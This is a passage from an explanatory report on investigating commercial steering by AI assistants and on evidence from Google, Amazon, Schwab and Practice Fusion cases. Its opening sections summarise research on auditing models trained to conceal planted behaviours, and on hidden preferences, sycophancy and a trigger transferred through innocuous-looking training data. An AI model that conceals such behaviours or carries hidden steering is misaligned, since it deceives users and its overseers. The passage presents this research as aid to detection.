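| Marks and colleagues | Queries only | The one team failed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the best query tool | 58.0% succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and tools for examining internals | All did worse than the best query tool; the weakest reached 22.3% |
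| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared queries, politician unknown | 0% detection |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared queries, politician known | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Lamerton and Roger | An AI reader with 100 random training examples | Top rating for at least one planted example in each diluted dataset |

None of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools used the training data directly, so their benchmark cannot show whether reading it works better than querying the model. Their best tool had the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, from many different openings supplied by a second model. Public chat websites don't allow this, so investigators should ask for a test environment that does.

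The results also depended on how the researchers had trained each model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then undergone stronger training in concealment. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from an older benchmark and found that the more retraining improved a model's general abilities, the better one tool for reading internals recovered its planted rule. A tool's success rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its success on a deployed assistant.

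Commercial steering should in one respect be easier to find than most of these behaviours, because investigators can learn from the deployer's contracts who pays it. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had no success until they knew whom the model favoured. Ordinary conversation was also enough to identify self-promotion, the planted behaviour closest to steering, in Sheshadri and colleagues' models. Subtle steering towards a few partners on a few subjects would be harder to detect.

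### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A search can fail even if investigators read every example and recognise everything suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the preference and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

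Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was still 18 points when every sentence the teacher paraphrased was critical of dolphins. The effect was strong for two of the five animals they tested, weak for two, and not statistically significant for owls.

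A judge model can pass a preference to a student model through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that preferred a certain animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge, yet its preference shifted towards the judge's animal by a small but measurable amount in 17 of the 48 settings. This fits Parikh's suspicion that models acquired brand preferences from the language models that judged their answers.

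These effects are fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found them when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common low-compute method called LoRA, but not when they trained all its weights. The effects also usually disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), animal preferences did not pass between two model families. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviours, including a hidden trigger, can also pass between models, though this too depends on the exact setup.

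Transfer between model families may be possible when someone selects the data carefully. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with 740,000 real pairs of rated answers and kept the 25,000 that best matched the preferences of a model told to flatter users. The selected pairs look unrelated to flattery, yet training on them made models from several families more sycophantic. A company could in principle filter ordinary ratings the same way, using a model told to favour partners. Every example would be genuine, and the evidence of steering would be in the filtering code.

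Hu and colleagues also developed a method to detect such effects, which searches for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset and then asks the model to describe that prompt. It identified the hidden animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences. It also recovered descriptions of flattery or malice from the selected ratings for almost all the models they tested. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) instead train a model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and look for the change that all the resulting versions share. Their method always finds some shared change, even if the teacher had no hidden preference, so an investigator must then test what that change does. Both methods require the model's weights.

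Investigators with subpoena-level access can take the simpler route of investigating the teacher. They should demand the name, version and prompts of every model that wrote, selected or scored training data, and then test those models with matched pairs of queries. An instruction in the teacher's prompt to favour partner hotels would be better evidence than anything hidden in its numbers. If the teacher shows no preference for partners, hidden transfer from it is unlikely to explain the assistant's behaviour.

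### How publishers inspected OpenAI's training data

The copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI shows how difficult it can be to inspect training data. The publishers suing OpenAI gave their account in a July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, The Times asked in February 2024 for documents about the use of its articles in training and a complete list of the data. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco, where the publishers' experts would search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court ordered this arrangement.

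The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some software they had requested and had shut down searches in progress. On 20 November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the dedicated machines. Press reports described the erasure as accidental. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

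In the 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI had been able to search its data all along and had already looked for their articles. They say they confirmed this only in April 2026, when an OpenAI witness testified a second time. OpenAI had earlier told them that the search tool they had identified did not do what they asked for. The motion presents one side of the dispute, and much of the testimony it relies on is redacted.

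Investigators should start by questioning the company's engineers under oath about what search tools they have and what searches they have already run. An inspection agreement should list the software the company will install and bar the company from interrupting searches. It should also require that the results be copied daily to storage that the company's staff cannot alter.

An investigation into steering may avoid some of these problems because there is less data to search. The publishers had to search the huge collections of text from which models first learn. A deployer that wants its assistant to favour partners is more likely to use example answers and ratings, which take up much less space. Under a protective order, investigators could ask for a copy to search on their own machines.

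### Why public summaries are too coarse

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers use the European Commission's template to report broad categories of data, approximate sizes and the main web domains from which they collected text. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data.

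Neither summary has to include individual examples, rater guidelines or reward definitions. A company could report that it used "synthetic conversations about travel" whether it trained the model on 3,000 impartial answers or 3,000 that recommend partner hotels. A summary of a rented model may also leave out data the deployer added later.

Investigators can still use the summaries as leads. If a summary lists data licensed from a hotel group that also pays the deployer commission, they can demand that dataset and the licensing contract. They can also compare the summary with the company's internal list of datasets and ask about anything missing.

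### When the training data is innocent

If a search of the training data doesn't find the steering, the most likely reason is that it is somewhere else, such as the system prompt. An operator can add a sponsor list to a prompt in minutes, while training a preference into a model takes data, computing time and several engineers. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sponsorship was only in the prompt, so even a perfect search of the models' training data would not have found it.

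Investigators should replay queries without the known commercial inputs before they spend months on training data. If the preference for partners disappears, its cause is in the prompt, the catalogue or the ranking code. If it remains and the deployer uses a supplier's model, investigators can test the supplier's original version. If the preference appears only in the deployer's version, the deployer's own training examples, ratings and rewards are worth searching. A preference that appears in both versions probably came from the supplier.

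Training can also contribute to steering without any example that favours a partner. The models in the flight experiment differed widely in how often they followed the same kinds of sponsor instructions. Some of that difference may come from examples that taught the models how far to follow a company's instructions when they conflict with a customer's interests. Those examples need not mention hotels, airlines or commissions, because the commercial instruction would still come from the prompt, and a company could have included them for good reasons.

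## Internal documents: how ad-tech, marketplace and investment cases showed intent

The Trivago case left open what the company's managers knew, and internal documents can help answer that kind of question. An email to an executive is evidence of what the executive knew and when. A proposal to launch a change often gives the purpose of the change, such as meeting a revenue target. A company's A/B test results may also include its own estimate of how much the change harms users.

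Suppose a travel site's launch review contains the line "Partner boost: revenue +4%, repeat bookings −1%, approved". The line connects the change to revenue, suggests that customers were less satisfied, and shows that whoever approved the launch had seen both figures.

### Google Shopping

Google's comparison shopping service shows prices from different online shops and competes with independent comparison sites. In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search by placing this service prominently at the top of its results. Google's ranking algorithms could push rival comparison sites down the page, but Google did not apply them to its own service. The Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000 and ordered it to use the same methods to position and display its own service and its rivals'.

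The best-known internal document in the case, from 2006, contains the sentence "Froogle simply doesn't work," about the first version of the service. This is evidence that Google knew its service was weak shortly before it began promoting it in 2008, but it proves little on its own because Google could have improved the service in the meantime.

The Commission relied much more on data. It analysed 5.2 terabytes of Google's search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. About 95% of clicks on ordinary results went to the ten on the first page, and about 1% went to the top result on the second page.

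The Commission also used experiments that moved results to other positions, since Google could argue that people click the top result because it is the most relevant. When the first result was moved to third place, it lost about half of its clicks although its content had not changed. Such experiments separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, which neither emails nor ordinary click data can do.

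The Commission did not have to prove that Google intended to harm its rivals, because European law judges an abuse of dominance by the conduct and its likely effects. It used the internal documents as supporting evidence rather than as the basis of its case.

The EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021, annulling only a part of the decision that concerned the market for general search. Google had offered its own experiment, which measured how rivals' traffic changed when Google removed its shopping boxes from the page. The court considered this the wrong comparison, because the boxes and the demotion of rivals worked together, and a proper baseline would have removed both. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, appealed to the European Court of Justice, which dismissed the appeal in September 2024.

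The decision is still leading to lawsuits. Comparison sites have used it to claim damages in Britain, where the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025) addressed a preliminary question in several of the claims. In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay two German comparison companies a total of about €572 million.

### Google's hidden auction projects

Many websites sell their advertising space through auctions held while a page loads. Google supplied the software publishers used to sell the space, the exchange that ran the auctions and one of the main tools advertisers used to bid. In a 2016 email, a Google executive asked whether there was a problem with owning all three, and wrote, "The analogy would be if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE." The email shows that someone at Google recognised a conflict of interest, but not that Google exploited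 it.

Documents about specific projects are better evidence of that. In a separate lawsuit against Google, a group of states led by Texas described one such project, Project Bernanke, which began in 2013. Suppose two advertisers using Google's tool bid $10 and $8 for a space, and the best outside bid is $6. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the publisher should receive $8 before fees. According to the states, Google withheld the $8 bid from the exchange and paid the publisher $6. It still charged the winner $8 and put the remaining $2 into a pool, which it used to raise its advertisers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost.

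Neither customer could have detected this, because the advertiser paid the price it expected and the publisher saw an ordinary auction that cleared at $6. Only someone with records from both sides of the transaction could see the difference. In a court filing that became public by accident in 2021, Google acknowledged that it had not disclosed the project's details to publishers but denied wrongdoing.

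The US Department of Justice and several states sued Google in Virginia in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and publishers' ad software, and illegally tied the two products together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the policies at issue, including "First Look", which gave Google's exchange the first chance to buy an ad space, and "Last Look", which let it see the best rival bid before deciding whether to beat it. Google's liability for monopolisation did not depend on whether it had hidden these policies from its customers.

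The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused and ordered changes to Google's conduct instead. Google must let competing exchanges work with its publisher software on equal terms, and its main bidding tool may not favour Google's exchange unless that serves the advertiser's instructions. Montoya, who criticises the rules as too weak, reports that they will last six years and that a monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge also declined to make Google publish the code for its auction logic, so outsiders will depend on the monitor to find any new hidden project.

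The European Commission has taken a harder line on the same conduct and considers the sale of part of Google's services the only adequate remedy, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). Private lawsuits also continue. The Atlantic sued Google in January 2026 over programs including Project Bernanke, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising.

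### An outside audit and leaked documents about Amazon

In October 2021, two teams of journalists published investigations of Amazon's search results within a day of each other, one using only the public website and the other using thousands of pages of internal documents.

Adrianne Jeffries and Leon Yin of The Markup ran 3,492 popular searches on Amazon's American site. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on Amazon made up 5.8% of products in the sample but took the top position 19.5% of the time. Jeffries and Yin could predict correctly about seven times out of ten whether Amazon would place a product first, knowing only whether it belonged to this group. Amazon often ranked these products above competitors with better ratings or more reviews. It denied favouring its brands in search results.

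Aditya Kalra and Steve Stecklow of Reuters examined emails, strategy papers and business plans from Amazon's operations in India. The documents described a technique called "search seeding", which employees used to put newly launched AmazonBasics products among the first two or three search results. A 2016 strategy paper also set out a plan to use data from Amazon's Indian site to develop products for another of its own brands. Amazon called the claims incorrect and unsubstantiated, and said it ranked products by relevance to the search.

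The Markup's audit found a pattern across thousands of searches, but customers' preferences or some unmeasured quality could have produced part of it. Kalra and Stecklow's documents showed a method and its purpose, since a technique for placing new products near the top can't depend on sales those products haven't had yet. The documents didn't show how many searches the technique affected.

The documents alone don't explain the pattern in the audit, because the two concern different countries and some of the documents were several years older than the audit. To connect them, an investigator would need the American site's ranking code or launch records. With Amazon's logs, the investigator could also rerun old searches without the seeding and count how many top results changed.

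### The FTC's case over irrelevant advertisements

The FTC and a group of states filed an antitrust case against Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that it filled its search results with advertisements it knew were irrelevant. Employees called such advertisements "defects". In one example from the complaint, quoted by Vice, a search for water bottles returned an advertisement for buck urine in the first sponsored position.

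According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives at a key meeting to "[a]ccept more defects". Fortune (2023) also quotes the FTC's allegation that advertising revenue "eclipsed the revenue lost by degrading consumers' shopping experience".

If that is accurate, it is powerful evidence because it suggests Amazon had compared what it gained from advertisements with what it lost when shopping got worse. An outsider could count irrelevant advertisements but could not know that executives had weighed this trade-off. The size of the loss depends on how Amazon calculated it. Lost revenue measures Amazon's loss, so it leaves out the ten minutes a shopper wastes before buying the right water bottle. Investigators should therefore ask for the experiment behind such an estimate, including its measures of search time, abandoned searches and returns.

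Judge John Chun allowed the case to proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims. He will decide it without a jury in a trial due to start in Seattle on 29 March 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that on 25 November 2026 both sides answered each other's final major pretrial requests, and that replies are due on 23 December. The trial date might still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays to a related California trial should postpone the Seattle trial.

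Much of the pretrial argument concerns prices. The FTC alleges that since 2015 Amazon has used a mechanism, known internally as SC-FOD, that removes a seller's offer from the "Buy Box" when Amazon finds a lower price for the product elsewhere. The Buy Box contains the main purchase button, so losing it costs a seller many sales. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust. Investigators can search code, logs and messages for an internal name like SC-FOD.

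### The FTC's case over Amazon's ad auctions

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time alleging that it deceived the companies that advertise on its site. The complaint ties internal documents unusually closely to dated changes in an algorithm, though the case isn't about commercial steering of shoppers.

Amazon told advertisers that the winner of an auction pays about one cent more than the next highest bidder. According to the FTC, it stopped doing this in 2019 for its main type of advertisement, when it added a hidden "soft reserve price". Combining the complaint with Amazon's own description, and leaving out Amazon's adjustment for relevance, the price is roughly:

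price paid = min(winning bid, max(second price, soft reserve))

Suppose the winner bids $5.00 and the second price is $2.01. The winner pays $3.50 if the soft reserve is $3.50, and the full $5.00 bid if the soft reserve is $6.00. Unlike an ordinary minimum price, a soft reserve does not exclude any bidders, so an advertiser has no sign that it exists.

The documents quoted in the complaint are evidence of what Amazon's executives knew. Amazon's head of advertising described a "proxy 2nd price that we calculate", and notes from a 2024 discussion between senior executives include the phrase "clever non-transparent way to charge first price". There is also evidence that the description of the auction changed how advertisers bid. PPC Land reports that in February 2024 the head of one company asked Amazon's head of advertising whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if competitors bid under $2. When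 told that the price generally depended on the next lowest bid, he replied that he had therefore set a $5 bid on every keyword.

Amazon's internal reports show that advertisers paid their full bid on 4% of clicks over five weeks in autumn 2020 and on 79.1% by 2024. The complaint gives 70% for 2022 but 52–64% for five weeks in autumn 2023, so the reported share did not rise steadily. The company may have measured different auctions or periods. Investigators with the click records should recalculate the share for every week using the same definition, so that the defence can't dismiss the trend as a change in measurement.

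Amazon replies that it never charged advertisers more than they bid and that the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. It also estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion between 2021 and 2025 because it ranked ads partly by relevance. PPC Land points out that the two sides use different baselines. Amazon compares its auction with one that ranks ads only by bid, while the FTC compares the final price with the second price that Amazon's own system had already calculated. Both calculations could be correct, but only the FTC's can be used to check whether what Amazon told advertisers was true.

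### Schwab's robo-adviser

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages investments for its clients. Charles Schwab launched one in 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fees and no hidden fees. But it kept part of each client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the clients.

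Suppose a client has $100,000 in the service, $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank pays the client 0.5% on the cash and lends it at 2.5%, the bank keeps $200 a year. If the client's other investments return 6%, the cash would earn $600 invested the same way instead of $50, so holding it costs the client $550.

Clients could see how much cash they held and what it earned, but not how Schwab had chosen the amount. Schwab's disclosures said it sought the best returns through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, found otherwise. Its enforcement director said in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

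According to the SEC, Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. This undermined the obvious defence that a cautious investor might accept lower returns because cash is safer than shares. Schwab could have disputed the assumptions in a similar calculation by an outside economist, but analyses by its own staff were much harder to dispute. They also showed that the company had the information when it made its claims.

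In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's case, including about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement also required an independent consultant to review how the robo-adviser's disclosures and advertising were prepared.

The SEC did not have to prove that Schwab intended to deceive anyone. The violations listed in the SEC's summary were mainly of sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act, and negligence is enough to violate either. The SEC's case was about what Schwab had told clients, not whether the amount of cash it held was itself unlawful. This mattered because, a few days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action that accused Schwab of breaching its duty to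 clients by holding too much cash (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

### Weaknesses of document evidence

Investigators choose which documents to quote, and a large company produces so many that they can find support for almost any claim. Amazon makes this objection in the auction case, saying that the FTC reviewed about 1.5 million pages but relied on a few simplified explanations, and that employees use email to try out ideas they later abandon. If one page in 10,000 contained a careless remark, 1.5 million pages would contain 150 of them.

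To check a quotation, investigators should read the whole exchange, then find the meeting notes and the decision that followed. They should also check whether the writer could approve changes or was a junior employee complaining about them. Investigators can also take a random sample of all documents about a change and have two people record whether each one supports or contradicts the accusation. If 60 of 80 relevant documents describe the change as a way to raise revenue, the company can't easily call the quoted email unrepresentative.

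A slide proposing to rank hotels by commission proves only that someone proposed it. To show that the company did it, investigators need the approval, the code change and the first log entry that records the new ranking. An abandoned proposal can still be evidence of knowledge. If engineers tested a commission boost, found that it led to worse bookings and dropped it, executives who later approve a similar boost can't plausibly claim that nobody foresaw the problem.

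**Privilege and deletion** can keep the most revealing discussions from investigators. In the Google ad-tech case, the government presented evidence that employees had added lawyers to sensitive emails and used chats that deleted themselves after a day. Judge Brinkema wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but imposed no penalty because the remaining evidence was enough to decide the case. Privilege has also caused disputes in the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon. Law360's *FTC, Amazon Must Answer Attorney-Client Privilege Questions* reports that the judge asked both sides how privilege should affect his review of contested documents.

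Adding a lawyer to an email does not make it privileged unless the email's purpose was to get legal advice. Investigators can ask the judge to read disputed documents in private and decide whether they are privileged. Meanwhile, investigators can look for the same facts in experiment results, code and testimony. If chats have disappeared, investigators should ask the participants about them under oath and compare the dates of the gaps with those of product launches.

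Keyword searches can miss evidence when employees choose their words carefully. According to the FTC's complaint, an Amazon scientist was told in April 2024 to remove the word "surcharge" from a slide because staff had been advised to avoid it. That July, members of the auction team asked ChatGPT for alternatives. The suggestions included "profit extraction lever", and the team chose "performance premium". A search for "surcharge" would miss later documents that use only the new term.

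Starting from the code is safer. Investigators can find the setting that controls the price or ranking, then search internal documents for its name and the numbers it produces. They can also compare drafts, because deletions can be evidence of what the staff understood. In early 2022, an internal Amazon draft explaining a jump in advertising prices had a section on reserve prices. According to the complaint, a director said the document should not mention the type of auction, and the version that circulated on 9 February mentioned neither the auction nor the reserves.

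Steering that results from optimisation, without anyone having described it, is the hardest problem for investigators who rely on documents, and probably the most likely one with AI assistants. Suppose a travel company tests 200 versions of its assistant in a year and launches those that raise revenue. Some of them earn more because they happen to favour partner hotels. As the company keeps launching such versions, its assistant gradually becomes more biased, although no employee ever proposes favouring partners.

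Investigators can then find evidence of intent in the pattern of decisions by comparing how each tested version affected revenue and users.

| Result of the test | Versions tested | Versions launched |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose and user satisfaction fell | 40 | 30 |
| Revenue fell and user satisfaction rose | 40 | 4 |

In this example, the company launched 75% of the versions that helped revenue but hurt users, and 10% of those that helped users but hurt revenue. That difference shows its priorities even without an incriminating email. If the people who approved launches saw both measures each time, it is also evidence that they knew about the harm to users. To learn whether the assistant favours partners in particular, investigators would still have to replay queries through the successive versions and measure how often each version recommends partners.

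### Matching a launch document to a dated change in the logs

The most useful check on any document is to see whether the system changed when and how the document implies. Companies usually launch changes in stages, which gives investigators several dates to test. Suppose a launch plan says that a travel site will add a partner boost for 10% of users on 10 March, 50% on 17 March and everyone on 24 March. Before the launch, partner hotels receive 22% of recommendations. If the boost raises that share by eight percentage points for the users who receive it, the site's overall figures should be:

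| Period | Users with the boost | Partner hotels' share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 March | 0% | 22.0% |
| 10–16 March | 10% | 22.8% |
| 17–23 March | 50% | 26.0% |
| From 24 March | 100% | 30.0% |

A new advertising campaign by the partners might also raise their share in March, but probably not in these steps on these dates. Investigators can strengthen the test by comparing users with and without the boost on the same day. During the first week, the partners' share should be about 30% for users with the boost and 22% for everyone else.

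In that first week, the overall share for a single day is too noisy to show the expected rise reliably. With 10,000 independent recommendations a day, its margin of error is about 0.8 points, as large as the rise itself. The margin for the whole week is about 0.3 points, so the rise should be visible in the weekly share. If the logs show no change by the end of March, the company may never have launched the boost, or the logs may be wrong, and the deployment records should show which.

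According to the FTC's complaint about Amazon's auctions, the auction team effectively removed a limit on the surcharge for individual clicks on 10 December 2021, and prices jumped over the next five days. From 13 December, more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. A vice-president called an emergency meeting on 17 December, and by 20 December the team had drafted a reply that attributed the price rise to shoppers' behaviour around Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

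Investigators with the logs could test both explanations. If removing the limit caused the jump, the share of clicks charged at the full bid should have risen sharply on 10 December, mostly in auctions where the limit had previously held the price down. If holiday demand caused it, prices should also have risen for Amazon's display advertisements, which, according to the complaint, did not yet have the hidden reserve. Investigators could also compare the same dates in earlier years.

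Companies can make such changes hard to detect by timing them carefully or introducing them gradually. According to an internal Amazon document quoted by PPC Land, the team relaxed its limits when there were enough "confounders (e.g., seasonality)" to make the effect difficult to notice. PPC Land also reports that in September 2025 a federal court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, after finding that Google had raised search ad prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary variation.

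A before-and-after comparison of average prices could miss increases like these. Twenty steps of 0.5% raise a price by about 10%, yet each step may be smaller than normal day-to-day variation. Investigators should therefore take the dates of the changes from the system's settings history instead of looking for jumps in the data. Replaying the system with the first and last settings then shows the combined effect of all the steps.

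## What drug-marketing cases show about proving influence

Investigators can use logs to show that a company changed its recommendations, but some legal claims also require proof that people made different decisions as a result. Researchers and courts have long dealt with this problem in drug marketing.

Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices to promote their products, often over a free meal, a practice called detailing. It works well enough that, since the 1980s, educators with no commercial interest have used the same one-to-one format to teach doctors about medical evidence, according to *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*. Detailing resembles commercial steering because a company pays to influence an adviser patients rely on, and patients don't see the payment during the appointment. American drug companies must publicly report their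 payments to doctors, so researchers can compare payments with prescriptions, but investigators of an AI assistant usually need a subpoena to get similar data.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money partly by building alerts for drug companies. The alerts appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open, and suggested tests or treatments. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It also admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which describes how an unnamed opioid maker paid for an alert about pain. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later admitted making the payments, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty*.

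The two companies began talking in 2013 and discussed software that would help doctors judge whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, partly by checking for a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and instead developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which are more dangerous than immediate-release ones and were more profitable for Purdue.

In spring 2015 a Practice Fusion sales director forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue would earn 5.8 to 7.8 times what it spent. The sales director told colleagues to leave this return out of the written proposal because they would "walk the client through" it. An investigator who obtained only the proposal would have missed the forecast, so demands for documents should also cover sales staff's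 spreadsheets and meeting notes.

The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, a total of $959,700. Under the contract, the project was to follow evidence-based guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But in its notes on the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for those products. In May an employee reported that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", an increase in prescriptions, as the main objective.

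Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016 its director of electronic marketing asked for a checkbox where doctors could record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's sales director, who was not a doctor, replied with a draft that listed these opioids as a treatment option. The company's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the change.

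The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three stages:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to create a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

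The menu listed ten options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. Opioid therapy was seventh, with extended-release opioids mentioned in brackets. The alert "would have looked innocuous enough" to doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). A black-box audit of the menu would have found opioids presented in the same way as the nine other options.

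The equal terms were part of the problem. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, and to consider them only for patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Employees of both companies read this advice while designing the alert. The alert still offered extended-release opioids for moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid. Investigators can find this kind of steering by comparing the rules that trigger a recommendation with an independent standard. If they don't have the rules, they can enter invented patients whose records differ only in the pain score or the history of opioid use.

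In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. It reported a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, and said that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment in its comparison. The pain result is evidence that both companies had a reason to question the alert, but it does not prove that the drugs worked worse, because doctors may prescribe them to patients whose pain is hardest to treat.

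A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then sent documents for a legal review but did not explain the program's commercial aim in them. The alert continued until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times in all.

According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and tried to limit what it handed over in response to subpoenas. Prosecutors carried out part of the investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only in spring 2019, when prosecutors told it they were ready to bring charges. This resistance is another reason to demand records from sponsors as well as the deployer.

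### What the company admitted and what prosecutors alleged

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. It also admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, but it did not admit to a specific number. The Department of Justice (2020) put the number in the tens of thousands in its criminal charges.

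| Evidence | Status | Proposition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue paid for the alert, and its marketers asked for changes that would promote its drugs | Admitted | 1 and 3 |
| Practice Fusion forecast the extra opioid revenue | Admitted | 4 |
| The alert departed from guidelines that employees had read | Admitted | 2 and 4 |
| Doctors who received the alert prescribed more extended-release opioids | Admitted | 2, together with the guidelines |
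| The alert caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions | Alleged | 2, together with the guidelines |
| A Purdue doctor wrote that the program "can not look as if we are causing a change" in prescriptions | Alleged | 4, but only indirectly, because it concerns the sponsor's knowledge |
| Drug companies influenced thirteen other alerts | Alleged | 1 and 3 |

The civil case also covered the thirteen alerts other than the pain alert. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists all fourteen arrangements, which Practice Fusion made between November 2013 and August 2017. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them and, in some cases, wrote the text. In at least one case, Practice Fusion's lawyers had noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard".

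The agreement gives the dates of these arrangements but not the drugs or sponsors, so outsiders can't tell whether each alert harmed patients. Some sponsored alerts might help patients. For example, a vaccine manufacturer paid for one of Practice Fusion's earlier programs, and a reminder to give a recommended vaccine could benefit both the patient and the sponsor.

The $145 million is a poor measure of the harm from the pain alert because it also covered other conduct. About $26.4 million was a fine and forfeiture for the alert. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the other $118.6 million resolved civil claims over all fourteen arrangements and allegations that Practice Fusion had lied about its software's features to get it certified.

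The company also had to publish the documents behind its admissions. The Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution* (2020) announced a website with more than 400 of them. Such collections can be useful to outside investigators. For *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, researchers searched an archive of more than 3 million opioid-industry documents to study the industry's influence on NarxCare, an AI tool that suggests changes to opioid prescriptions.

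### Misleading measures of the alert's effect

STAT (2020) reported that more than 140,000 patients received opioid prescriptions after an alert in 2016 and 2017. That number doesn't measure the alert's effect, because many of these patients would have received opioids anyway.

At a public symposium, Practice Fusion and Purdue presented a more flattering figure, a fall from 33.1% to 20.2% in the share of pain treatment plans that included opioids. But the alert also caused doctors to record thousands more plans each month. If the number of plans rose from 1,000 to 6,000 a month, for example, the number with opioids would rise from 331 to 1,212 despite the lower share. According to the Department of Justice, the two companies did not analyse actual prescriptions for the presentation.

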